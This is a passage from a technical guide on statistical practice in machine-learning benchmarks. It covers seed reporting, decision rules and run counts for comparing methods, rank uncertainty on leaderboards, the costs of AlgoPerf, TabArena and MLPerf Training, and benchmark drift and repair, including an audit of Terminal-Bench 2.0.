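Readers also need to know what changed between the runs, because "three seeds" can mean several things. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed determined the initial weights and dropout but was never passed to the data-shuffling code, so all three runs used the examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and gives the one-line fix, but many similar errors must go unnoticed. A benchmark can guard against them by giving each source of randomness its own seed and recording all the seeds. It should also state whether the runs share a data split and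 a hyper-parameter search.

A paper has to report the number of runs alongside any measure of spread. Picard recommended reporting the minimum and maximum along with the average and standard deviation, but the gap between minimum and maximum grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap averages 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 3.1 with ten, so a method can look less stable just because its developers ran it more times.

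Papers print either the standard deviation or the standard error after a ± sign, so the figure needs a label. If ten runs average 85.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. The standard deviation measures how far a user's own run may fall from the average, and more runs won't make it smaller. The standard error measures how precisely the ten runs estimate the average. Dividing by the square root of the number of runs is correct only if the runs are independent. If they all share one hyperparameter search or one data split, the report should state that the standard error excludes variation from that source.

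For the ten runs above, a complete statement would be: "Mean 85.0, standard deviation 0.5, standard error 0.16 over ten runs with new initial weights, data order and dropout. All runs used one split and one search of 50 trials, so variation from these is not included." The test-sampling error belongs beside it as a separate figure. If the benchmark saves each model's answer to every test example, others can calculate how much of the spread comes from the finite test set and how much from real differences between the trained models.

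## Deciding whether one method beats another

Even with a complete list of scores, readers need a rule for deciding which method is better. The rules in use differ greatly in how often they lead to the wrong decision.

### Five decision rules

| Rule | A counts as better if | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | A's best score is higher | Noise is much smaller than the gap, and both methods had the same number of runs |
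| Difference of means against a threshold | A's average is higher by more than a set amount δ | Somebody knows a δ that suits the noise |
| t-test | The difference in averages is large compared with its standard error | Runs are independent, and their averages roughly follow a bell curve |
| Paired comparison | The differences within pairs of runs favor A | The two runs in a pair share their split and seeds, and the pairs are independent of each other |
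| Probability of outperforming | A wins clearly more than half of the pairs | Pairs are independent, and how often A wins matters more than by how much |

For *n* runs of each method, the t-test computes

$$t=\frac{\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B}{\sqrt{(\hat\sigma_A^2+\hat\sigma_B^2)/n}}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the average scores, and each σ̂ is the standard deviation of one method's scores. With many runs, a difference is significant at the 5% level if *t* is above about 2 or below −2. With three runs each, the limit is 2.78, because three scores give a poor estimate of the spread.

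Pairing helps because a hard test split lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of their difference falls to 1.4 points, and a quarter as many runs give the same precision. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing even where it may not help, as with the initial weights of two different architectures, because it does no harm.

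They also proposed the last rule in the table. The researcher computes the share of pairs that A wins, then repeatedly draws the same number of pairs at random with replacement and recomputes the share each time. The middle 95% of these results form the confidence interval. A counts as better only if the win is both significant, meaning the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, and meaningful, meaning the upper end is above a set level, for which they suggest 0.75.

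| Pairs of runs | Pairs A wins | Share | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 1.00 | Could be noise |
| 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.87 | A is better |
| 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 | A wins more often, but too rarely to matter |

The second condition is lenient. In the middle row, A passes with a share of 0.70 because the data do not rule out 0.75. Good evidence that the probability is at least 0.75 would require the lower end of the interval to be above 0.75.

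The interval is also unreliable with very few runs. If A wins all three pairs, every random redraw contains only wins, so both ends of the interval are exactly 1. Yet if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win all three pairs a quarter of the time.

### How often the rules go wrong

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated three of these rules using the variances they had measured on their five tasks. They varied the gap between the methods so that A's true probability of outperforming B ranged from 0.4 to 1. A false positive means declaring A better when it isn't, and a false negative means failing to declare A better when its probability of outperforming B is at least 0.75.

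| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Single run against a threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Mean of 50 runs against the same threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 pairs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs misses more real advantages than using a single run because of the threshold, which was set at about two standard deviations of a single run's score to match the average improvement in published results. If scores follow a bell curve, a method with a lead of that size has a probability of about 0.92 of outperforming the other. Averaging 50 runs measures the lead so precisely that the rule rejects nearly every advantage with a probability between 0.75 and 0.92, while a single run sometimes exceeds the threshold by luck.

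The result is therefore a poor argument against comparing means. A t-test on 50 independent runs of each method would detect an advantage of 0.75 almost every time. With enough runs, much smaller advantages would also be statistically significant, which is why the rule with two conditions is useful.

The 0.75 threshold is a convention. Bouthillier and colleagues say that each research community should set its own, and suggest 0.75 because it separated noise from published improvements fairly well on their tasks. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, 0.75 corresponds to a lead of about 0.95 standard deviations. Someone who trains a model once may not care about a smaller lead, while a company that retrains thousands of models may value a method that wins 60% of the time.

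Showing that one method beats another takes many more runs when its probability of winning a paired comparison is lower. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, the sample-size formula gives 29 pairs of runs for a probability of 0.75, 181 for 0.6 and 722 for 0.55.

### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs for a t-test follows from the standard error. With *n* runs per method and a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference in averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). To be significant, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for *n* gives

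$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds. The last column of the table below converts each gap into a probability of outperforming, assuming scores are normally distributed.

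| True gap | Runs per method | Probability of outperforming |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 0.76 |
| 3 points | 44 | 0.66 |
| 2 points | 99 | 0.61 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Even if a researcher ran each method 99 times to establish a two-point gain, the gain would probably fail the 0.75 condition. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs because it treats σ as known. A t-test estimates σ from the same runs, so it needs 17 runs instead of 16 in the first row.

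This formula should use the standard deviation between independently trained models, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a finite test set. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), evaluating each run more times only slightly reduced the number of training runs needed. To detect a five-point gap between two networks that learn to act in a simulated world, a paired test needed 43 seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three.

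Small experiments can easily miss real differences between methods. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a test with five seeds per method found no significant advantage on one noisy task, but 15 seeds showed a clear advantage over every baseline. In simulations based on the first five seeds, where a baseline's worst-case score was 1.5 times the new method's, the test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15.

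The same arithmetic applies when two systems are trained only once each. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with six seeds and measured unequal treatment of ethnic groups as the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. This measure had a standard deviation of 0.108 between seeds. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, so the two systems must differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × 0.108, or 0.30, before seeds alone are unlikely to explain the gap. For Verma's models, the same rule requires a gap of about 14 points.

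The usual accuracy check did not reveal this variation, because the six models' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings like those used in training. The standard deviation therefore has to be calculated on the metric the claim is about. Ginjala and colleagues add that six runs give only a rough estimate of it, so the seed counts they calculate from it are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

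### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small, though researchers often take it to show that two methods perform equally well. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a test that can support a claim of equal performance. The researcher chooses in advance a margin too small to matter, then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the methods. The methods count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

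In one example, a study by Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, which is inside the 0.01 margin for equivalence, but the test could not confirm equivalence. With that much noise, a test with two runs per method would confirm it only about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

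### Comparing methods across datasets

A claim that A is better in general needs several datasets, and each dataset then counts as one observation. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argued against using a t-test here, because a point may not mean the same on every dataset and one extreme result can distort the average. He recommended the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which works as follows:

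1. For each dataset, subtract one method's score from the other's.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with rank 1 for the smallest.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets that A won, and separately those that B won.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a table of critical values.

Demšar applied this test to a decision-tree program on 14 datasets, with and without tuning one setting. The ranks summed to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the default. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant if the smaller sum is at most 21, so tuning helped. Large wins count for more than small ones in this test, but a single huge win can't decide the result.

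A simpler alternative, the sign test, only counts wins. It suits scores that are hard to compare across datasets, but it has less power. With ten datasets, a method has to win on nine for the difference to be significant. Some researchers count only the wins that are significant on their own, which Demšar considered a mistake. If A beat B on all 1,000 datasets, luck would be an implausible explanation even if no single win was significant.

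These tests need more datasets than most papers have. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers typically use three to five. One of two equally good methods would win on all five datasets 6% of the time, so neither test can reach the 5% level, however many seeds each method gets. For small collections, Bouthillier and colleagues point to a proposal by Dror and others to accept a method only if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for the number of tests. This rule becomes too strict as datasets are added, and Demšar's tests are then the better choice.

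### Many methods at once

Comparing every pair of ten methods takes 45 tests. If all ten are equally good and each test uses the 5% level, about two pairs will appear to differ by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's procedure detects every difference that Bonferroni does, and usually more. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

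Testing fewer pairs also helps, provided the researcher chooses them before seeing the results. Demšar compared four versions of the decision-tree program on the same 14 datasets. Their average ranks were 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14, with the default version last. The Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ more than chance would allow, found that the versions were not all equal. For comparing every pair, Demšar used the Nemenyi test, which requires two average ranks to differ by at least

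$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

for *k* methods and *N* datasets. The constant *q* is 2.569 for four methods, so the critical difference was 1.25. The largest observed difference was 1.18, and no pair passed. But if the question had been only whether tuning improves on the default, there would have been three comparisons instead of six, and Holm's procedure found two of the three tuned versions significantly better. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, later offered more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs.

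### Leaderboards with ties

A leaderboard that gives every method its own place implies more certainty than the data usually support. Demšar's critical-difference diagram places methods along a line by average rank and connects those whose average ranks don't differ significantly. A leaderboard can also show a range of possible ranks for each method. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a version that tests every pair with Holm's correction. Out of 20 methods, one that is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than five could rank anywhere from third to 15th.

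Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated a range of ranks for each of 173 AI systems that had attempted the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ranked the systems again on 5,000 smaller, randomly drawn sets of tasks. The two tied leaders each had an 80% range from first to sixth place. Grouping systems with overlapping ranges put 13 in the top tier. The 500 tasks are too few to order the systems within a tier, though those systems may still differ in quality.

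The leaders' score of 79.2% was also probably about 0.9 points too high, because the system in first place was probably lucky with the tasks. The record on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues studied finished systems and considered only the choice of tasks. On a leaderboard of learning methods, the ranges would also have to include training variance, so more methods would probably share the top tier.

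### State-of-the-art claims on ten leaderboards

Oh's *Position* paper applied the three checks from the section on metrics to every pair among the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or the top 14 for time series. The checks cover the size of the lead, the share of tasks won and dependence on a few tasks. The table gives the share of pairs that passed all three.

| Leaderboard | Subject | Pairs that passed |
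|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Exam questions for language models | 61% |
| Open VLM | Models that read images and text | 58% |
| LiveBench | Language models | 56% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 54% |
| VBench | Video generation | 46% |
| TabArena, regression | Predicting numbers from tables | 42% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Sorting table rows into several classes | 41% |
| TabArena, binary | Sorting table rows into two classes | 39% |
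| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 38% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 25% |

Overall, 811 of 1,702 leads survived. The last two rows cover the same models and datasets, but squaring the errors lets one unusual dataset dominate the average. On HELM MMLU, leads among the top ten models, which attract the most attention, failed more often than leads among the top 60.

Bouthillier's 0.75 is a share of repeated runs, so it isn't directly comparable to the requirement to win 60% of tasks, which Oh describes as more lenient. Oh's checks do not involve retraining, so a lead that passed all of them could still disappear with new seeds.

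Oh argues that an average can justify choosing a model without justifying the claim that it is generally better. This is Oh's reply to the objection that users only need to know which model is best on average. Oh therefore asks researchers to write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and to report win rates and effect sizes beside it. Neither change requires new experiments.

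### Research groups with little compute

Most university groups couldn't do research on small improvements if it required 99 runs per method, and no analysis can get the information of 99 runs from three. With three runs per method, a t-test has 80% power only for gaps of about three standard deviations, and with five, for gaps of about two. But a group with few runs can still publish its result with a weaker claim. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) had only two seeds for its control condition. It estimated that the experiment could detect differences down to about 0.03 and based no claim on smaller ones.

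Besides pairing, a group with a small budget can look for a less noisy setup. Verma found that training with weights stored in four bits instead of 16 cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the runs needed for one claim from 56 to about seven. The conclusion applies to training with four-bit weights, and someone would have to check that it also holds with 16-bit weights.

A group that tests several ideas can use each run in more than one comparison. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with 16 combinations of design changes, usually with two seeds each. Every comparison used all the combinations, half on each side, so it had the precision of 16 runs against 16. The study also pooled the noise from all the repeated runs into one estimate, which assumes that the noise is similar in every combination. With 35 runs, it could test 15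 effects with a margin of 0.0043 nats, after correcting for the number of tests.

Benchmark organisers can help most by running the baselines many times and publishing every score. If a baseline already has 100 runs, comparing it with 8 runs of a new method is about as precise as comparing 15 runs of each. The group testing the new method must use the same environment and protocol. If the organisers also publish their seeds and splits, the group can pair its runs with theirs.

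## Complete benchmarks and what they cost to run

Running baselines repeatedly is expensive, so every working benchmark cuts costs somewhere. AlgoPerf, TabArena and MLPerf Training do this in different places because they compare different things. MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, runs AlgoPerf and MLPerf, while researchers from several institutions maintain TabArena. The table describes AlgoPerf's first competition, version 0.1 of TabArena and the rules for MLPerf's main division.

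| | AlgoPerf | TabArena | MLPerf Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Training algorithms | Learning methods for tabular data | Computer systems |
| What it fixes | Hardware, networks, data, targets, time limits | Datasets, splits, metrics, number of trials | Network, data, target, optimiser, most hyper-parameters |
| What entrants choose | Update rule, batch size, choice of training examples, search space | Model, its preprocessing, search space, hardware | Chips and how many, software, number formats, a few hyper-parameters |
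| What it repeats | Five tuning studies per task | Selection and training on 9 or 30 splits per dataset | Training, a set number of times per task |

### AlgoPerf

Entrants to AlgoPerf could write only four functions, which updated the weights, set up the optimiser's state, chose the examples for each batch and set the batch size. The organisers' code did everything else. There were eight tasks, including translation, click prediction and two networks each for images and speech. Each run used a machine with eight V100 GPUs and had a time limit, which was about two hours for click prediction and 22 hours for the slowest image network.

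In the external-tuning track, each task was scored as follows:

1. The entrant supplied one search space for all tasks, or a list of five configurations.
2. The organisers trained with five configurations and noted how long the fastest one took to reach the validation target.
3. They repeated this study five times with new seeds.
4. The median of the five best times became the entry's time for the task.

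If an entry's best times in three studies were 6.0, 6.4 and 7.1 hours and it never reached the target in the other two, its time was the median, 7.1 hours. A third failure would have made it infinite. Only the fastest trial in each study counted, as if the user had five machines to try all the configurations at once. The self-tuning track assumed a single machine. Each study there had one trial, tuning time counted, and the time limit was three times as long.

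The competition drew 18 submissions from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo, which like Muon treats the weights as matrices, won the external-tuning track. Kasimbeg and colleagues calculate that it trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a close relative of AdamW. Distributed Shampoo reached the target on seven of the eight tasks, though it was the fastest on only two and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation.

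Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track and was the only entry to beat that track's baseline, by about 8%. It was also about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, although it used one configuration throughout and one machine instead of five.

These average speed-ups are a poor basis for a ranking because they count a missed target as if the entry had reached it just as time ran out. CASPR Adaptive came third by average speed-up, at 24%, although it had valid times on only four tasks. The official ranking uses performance profiles, which give no credit for a missed target.

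Only one submission, Generalized Adam, reliably reached the target for ResNet-50, an image classifier. Shampoo and the baseline each reached it in at least one study but fewer than three. With a single study per task, their success would have depended on luck. Kasimbeg and colleagues suspect that the search they used to set the target happened to suit this much-studied network.

To discourage entrants from fitting their algorithms to the known tasks, the organisers also tested every entry on six randomly drawn held-out variants, such as a network with a different activation function. If an entry failed a variant, they discarded its time on the original task. Ignoring the variants would have swapped two entries in the ranking and left the rest almost unchanged. This is only weak evidence that the variants were unnecessary, since entrants knew there would be variants and may have built more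 robust algorithms as a result.

Scoring took about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machines, or nearly 400,000 GPU-hours. An external-tuning entry needed 350 runs (14 tasks, with five studies per task and five trials per study) and took 3,469 hours on average, and a self-tuning entry took 1,847 hours. The organisers had already cut the number of trials per study from 20 in the 2023 design to five, and shortened the time limits of both speech tasks by 40%. The shorter limits meant raising the target word error rate for one of the speech tasks from 7.8% to 8.6%.

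Afterwards they proposed replacing the six variants with one or two ordinary tasks, shortening the time limits, moving to newer hardware and running three studies instead of five. With nine tasks and three studies, an external-tuning entry would need 135 runs instead of 350. Fewer studies would make the result a little less reliable. An entry that reaches the target in 80% of studies would get an infinite time on about 6% of tasks with five studies and 10% with three.

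AlgoPerf has since adopted part of this plan, which is why its current version has nine tasks and uses four GPUs. The ninth task is probably the language model listed as work in progress in Ecosyste.ms' *mlcommons/algorithmic-efficiency issues and pull requests*, a 2025 record of the project's development. By then the organisers had replaced the one-off competition with a rolling leaderboard and revised the time limits. One user objected that the new self-tuning limit for ResNet was half the time the Schedule-Free entry needed. A limit that is too tight saves compute, but it also fails runs that would have succeeded with more time.

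### TabArena

TabArena's maintainers put much of their effort into choosing data. They started with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. A dataset had to:

- pose a real prediction task that no other dataset in the benchmark already covered;
- come from real observations in table form, not from a formula or from images;
- suit a random split, which rules out forecasting;
- have between 500 and 250,000 training rows;
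- be free of leaks that nobody can undo, and of obvious ethical problems;
- have a licence for scientific use and be available for automatic download.

A program could check only size and duplication, so people had to judge the other criteria one dataset at a time. Erickson and colleagues published their notes on each decision so that others can dispute them. Only 12 of the 47 datasets passed from the study by Grinsztajn and colleagues, which found tree-based methods ahead at every tuning budget. Erickson and colleagues also found benchmarks that used the same dataset name for versions with different features or even different prediction targets, which made many comparisons across papers invalid.

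TabArena scores methods by nested cross-validation, using inner splits to choose a configuration and outer splits to measure its performance. The outer step divides a dataset into three parts and holds out each in turn for testing. The inner step divides the remaining two thirds into eight parts and trains each configuration eight times, leaving out a different part each time. The eight models from the configuration with the best score on the left-out parts then jointly predict the test part. TabArena repeats the outer step ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, giving 30 splits, and three times for larger ones, giving nine.

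Most methods get their default configuration and 200 random ones, with at most an hour per configuration on each outer split. One method therefore trains up to 201 × 8 × 30 = 48,240 models on a small dataset and 14,472 on a larger one. All the experiments together trained about 25 million models and took about 15 years of computing time, or roughly 19 seconds per model. This short training time makes so much repetition practical. By comparison, an average AlgoPerf run took more than 11 hours on eight GPUs.

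Every split uses the same 200 random configurations, and only the selection among them is repeated. The results therefore leave out the variation that would come from drawing a different set. With 200 configurations, this variation is probably small.

The leaderboard shows each method with default settings, after tuning, and after tuning plus a weighted average of the predictions from several configurations. The averaging changes the conclusions, because with it the best tuned neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees, the usual favourites for tables. These networks are newer than those Grinsztajn and colleagues tested, so the protocol explains only part of the change. Pretrained models for tables did best on small datasets, even without tuning, but some of them can't handle larger ones. TabPFNv2, for example, accepts at most 10,000 training rows, so TabArena runs it only on datasets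 within its limits.

The benchmark ranks methods by Elo rating, with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) at its default settings fixed at 1,000 points. Researchers and practitioners can submit a method by following a published procedure. For version 0.1, the maintainers worked with the inventors of newer methods to agree on most of those methods' search spaces, which partly addresses the concern about who chooses them. Entrants may use any hardware, and the benchmark records what they used. This is slightly unfair because a faster machine can finish configurations within the one-hour limit that a slower one has to abandon.

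### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training is meant to show which system trains a given model fastest. In its Closed division, everyone trains the same network with the same optimiser and data preparation, while the hardware varies. This is nearly the reverse of AlgoPerf. An entry's score on each task is the time it takes to reach a target quality. An Open division allows other models.

Even in the Closed division, entrants can't all use the same hyper-parameters. A system with thousands of GPUs needs larger batches than one with eight, and larger batches usually need a different learning rate. According to Kanter, who heads MLPerf, entrants may change settings such as the batch size and number format, but not the number of layers or the random ordering of the data. Entrants have different amounts of freedom in the two language-model tasks added in June 2026. Both models are mixtures of experts,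 which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks.

For the smaller one, GPT-OSS 20B, MLCommons (2026) lets entrants tune the batch size, the learning rate and its warmup. For the larger one, DeepSeek-V3, MLCommons (2026) requires a batch size *B* of at least 15,360 and ties the learning rate to it:

$$\text{learning rate}=2.4\times10^{-5}\sqrt{\frac{B}{16{,}384}}$$

All entrants also start training DeepSeek-V3 from the same partly trained model. Without this earlier training, the load on the sub-networks would have been uneven for about half of the run, and the benchmark would have measured how well systems handle an atypical phase of training.

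Any freedom to tune lets an entrant win with a better training recipe instead of a faster system. MLPerf therefore records how much training the reference program needs to reach the target, and a checker compares each entry with that record. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* explains that if a run needs fewer passes through the data than the reference with the same hyper-parameters, its time is scaled up. For example, if the reference needs ten passes, an entry that takes nine passes and 90 minutes is scored at 100 minutes. A benchmark of learning methods could not use this rule, because it cancels the advantage that such a benchmark is meant to detect.

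The number of runs depends on the task. For version 3.0, Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* gives a minimum of three runs for the language model GPT-3 and 40 for outlining tumors in medical scans. MLCommons drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the others. It estimates the remaining uncertainty very roughly at 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for the rest, so a 2% lead is within the uncertainty.

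The GPT-OSS 20B benchmark requires ten runs per entry, and each run took about 6.5 hours in the organisers' tests. At first, the amount of training needed to reach the target had a standard deviation of about 15% of its mean, so the average of ten runs had a standard error of nearly 5%. The organisers then made three changes that reduced the standard deviation to below 5% and the standard error to about 1.6%. They scored every checkpoint on the same 1,024 validation sequences instead of reshuffling them, raised Adam's constant ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and prescribed the spread of the initial weights. Without these changes, each entry would have needed about 90 runs to reach the same precision.

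Benchmarks of learning methods can copy the fixed validation set without becoming more expensive to run. They should not set Adam's ε, because it is part of the method and, as Choi and colleagues showed, can determine how well Adam performs.

The June 2026 round, version 6.0, had results for 95 systems from 24 organisations, using 13 types of accelerator (MLCommons, 2026). On the image generator FLUX.1, Oracle (2026) reported ten runs on 512 AMD MI300X GPUs that took between 70.8 and 76.3 minutes, with an official time of 74.4. NVIDIA needed 17.1 minutes with 512 of its GB300 GPUs. The gap between the two systems is more than fourfold, far larger than the variation between Oracle's runs, but we can't tell from the two times alone how much of it comes from the chips, the network or the software.

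Oracle's ten runs used about 6,350 GPU-hours for one result on one task. Entrants pay for their own runs and choose which tasks to enter. In version 6.1, released on 16 November 2026, AMD entered five of the seven tasks, according to AMD's *Posts by Sathish Sanjeevi*. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, writes that only NVIDIA's platform had results on all seven. Letting entrants pay keeps the organisers' costs down but leaves gaps in the results table. A benchmark of learning methods would have to fill those gaps before ranking entrants across tasks.

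### A worked cost estimate

Suppose a group wants to compare eight methods on ten datasets, with 50 trials per search and ten repeats. If it repeats the search every time, it needs

$$10\times 8\times 50\times 10=40{,}000\ \text{fits},$$

where a fit is one training run. Each search already produces a trained winner, so no further training is necessary. If the group searches once and then trains the winning configuration ten times, it needs

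$$10\times 8\times(50+10)=4{,}800\ \text{fits}.$$

At one GPU-hour per fit, a group with 32 GPUs would need about 52 days for the first plan and just over six days for the second. Nested cross-validation with eight inner folds, as in TabArena, would multiply the number of fits in the search by eight.

Useful plans exist between these two. The next table assumes, as in the earlier example, that runs sharing a search have a correlation of 0.3. The last column gives the standard error of one method's average on one dataset, in units of the standard deviation of a single complete repetition.

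| Searches per method and dataset | Fits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 10 runs | 4,800 | 0.61 |
| 2, then 5 runs for each winner | 8,800 | 0.47 |
| 5, then 2 runs for each winner | 20,800 | 0.36 |
| 10, keeping each winner | 40,000 | 0.32 |

The second search adds 4,000 fits and removes almost half of the excess error. Going from five searches to ten adds 19,200 fits and gains very little. The correlation is assumed, though, and a group can estimate it only by repeating a few searches.

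### What to cut first

The easiest way to save compute is to end runs once they can no longer affect the result. AlgoPerf stops a run when it reaches the target, and tighter time limits would sooner end runs that have no chance of reaching it. Removing avoidable noise from the scoring, as MLPerf did, takes no extra compute.

After that, the best thing to reduce is the number of repeated searches, to between two and five. Halving the trials from 50 to 25 would save nearly as much as halving the number of searches, but it does more damage when methods perform similarly, because their ranking may not have settled after 25 trials, as in the continuous-control tests by Omi and colleagues.

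The group could also repeat the searches for only the best methods. It would run the 4,800-fit plan for all eight methods and then give the best two ten new searches each, which takes another 10,000 fits. The total of 14,800 is well under half of the full plan. The final comparison should use only the new runs, because the first round favors methods that were lucky in it. However, a good method with an unlucky first search may never reach the second round.

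Datasets should usually be the last thing to cut. Using five datasets instead of ten would halve the cost, but no number of repeats could then support a claim about datasets in general. In AlgoPerf's results, leaving out any one of the eight tasks changed a winner in only one case. The organisers had also planned a qualifying round with three tasks, which account for about 22% of the time allowed for all eight. Those three identified the weak entries, but their ranking could differ substantially from the full one, so they are better suited to a first round than to a final result.

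### Reusing stored results

Reusing stored results saves more computation than any of these cuts, because the next group doesn't have to retrain the old methods. If results from the full plan were already published for the eight methods in the example, adding a ninth would take 5,000 fits instead of 45,000.

If a benchmark stores predictions for every example, later users can compute new metrics and make paired comparisons on single examples, which they can't do with scores alone. TabArena keeps the validation and test predictions of every model from its inner splits, so researchers can test new ways of combining models without training any. Of the 13 earlier benchmarks that Erickson and colleagues reviewed, two shared predictions, seven shared only scores and four shared nothing reusable.

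Training times are harder to reuse than accuracies. When AlgoPerf moved from eight GPUs to four, its old times were no longer useful as baselines. TabArena's accuracies can still be used after a change of machine, except for configurations that hit the one-hour limit, but its training times were measured on whatever hardware each entrant had.

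## Keeping a benchmark working over time

Without updates, a benchmark gradually stops working and its scores become less meaningful, because the libraries and websites it relies on change, users find errors in it, and methods improve until its tasks are too easy. But updating the benchmark makes old scores harder to compare with new ones.

### Drift, defects, saturation and retirement

Drift occurs when something outside the benchmark changes and breaks a task or alters its scores. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the AI company Poolside's coding models, describes a task in SWE-bench Verified whose tests rely on a page at w3.org. The site now refuses the request, so a correct solution could fail.

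A defect is an error in the benchmark itself. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, found in February 2025 that its Open LLM Leaderboard was marking some correct mathematics answers wrong because of their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the company re-evaluated 3,751 submissions. The average score on the mathematics questions rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

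A task is saturated when it has become too easy to separate the methods. The same leaderboard had already replaced its tests in 2024 because models were approaching human performance on the old ones, and *Challenging Human-Level Models* describes the new ranking as very different. Learning methods can also saturate a benchmark, and Omi and colleagues left out several environments because every algorithm they tried solved them easily. If a benchmark uses mean ranks or Elo ratings, keeping saturated datasets does some harm because the order of methods on those datasets is mostly due to chance.

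Retirement means the maintainers stop running the benchmark. Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. In a post announcing this, burtenshaw pointed users to leaderboards run by others.

### The Terminal-Bench audit

In November 2026, Buchanan and colleagues reported an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. Each task has an instruction, a container, a reference solution, resource limits and a test of the agent's work. People and language models had reviewed the tasks before release, but within months the benchmark had more than 50 open reports of faults.

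In the audit, one AI agent collected evidence on each task, including logs of earlier attempts and reports from users. A second agent judged whether the task was faulty and proposed a repair, and a third challenged that judgment and ran the reference solution. Human maintainers decided which repairs to accept. They repaired 28 tasks, some with more than one kind of fault, and released the result as version 2.1.

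| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and test disagree | 16 | The test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction did not mention this |
| Drift | 12 | A broken build left the test without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong ones |
| Environment or resource limits | 8 | Compiling a program on many processor cores at once used up the memory |

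Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. An agent here is a language model together with its harness, the program that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. Scores shifted by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. A high correlation is expected when 61 of the 89 tasks are unchanged and the agents differ widely in ability. It doesn't show that a comparison between two agents with similar scores would hold on both versions.

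The repairs helped weak agents less than strong ones. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so weak agents had little to gain, and the two weakest scored lower on the new version. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in success rates on the repaired tasks. Agents solved each of these at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards. On one, the success rate rose from 5% to 80%. On the task given as the drift example in the table, the success rate fell from 53% to 37% because the test no longer accepted wrong answers. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in another.

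The time limits also had a large effect. More than half of the failed attempts on the new version ran out of time. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's harness, Codex, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own. Multiplying the limits by 32 closed most of this gap, and cut the gap for GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. The differences between harnesses therefore came mostly from speed rather than ability. The maintainers raised the limits that were too tight, rather than tuning each one, so that the reference solution has at least 1.5 times the resources it needs.

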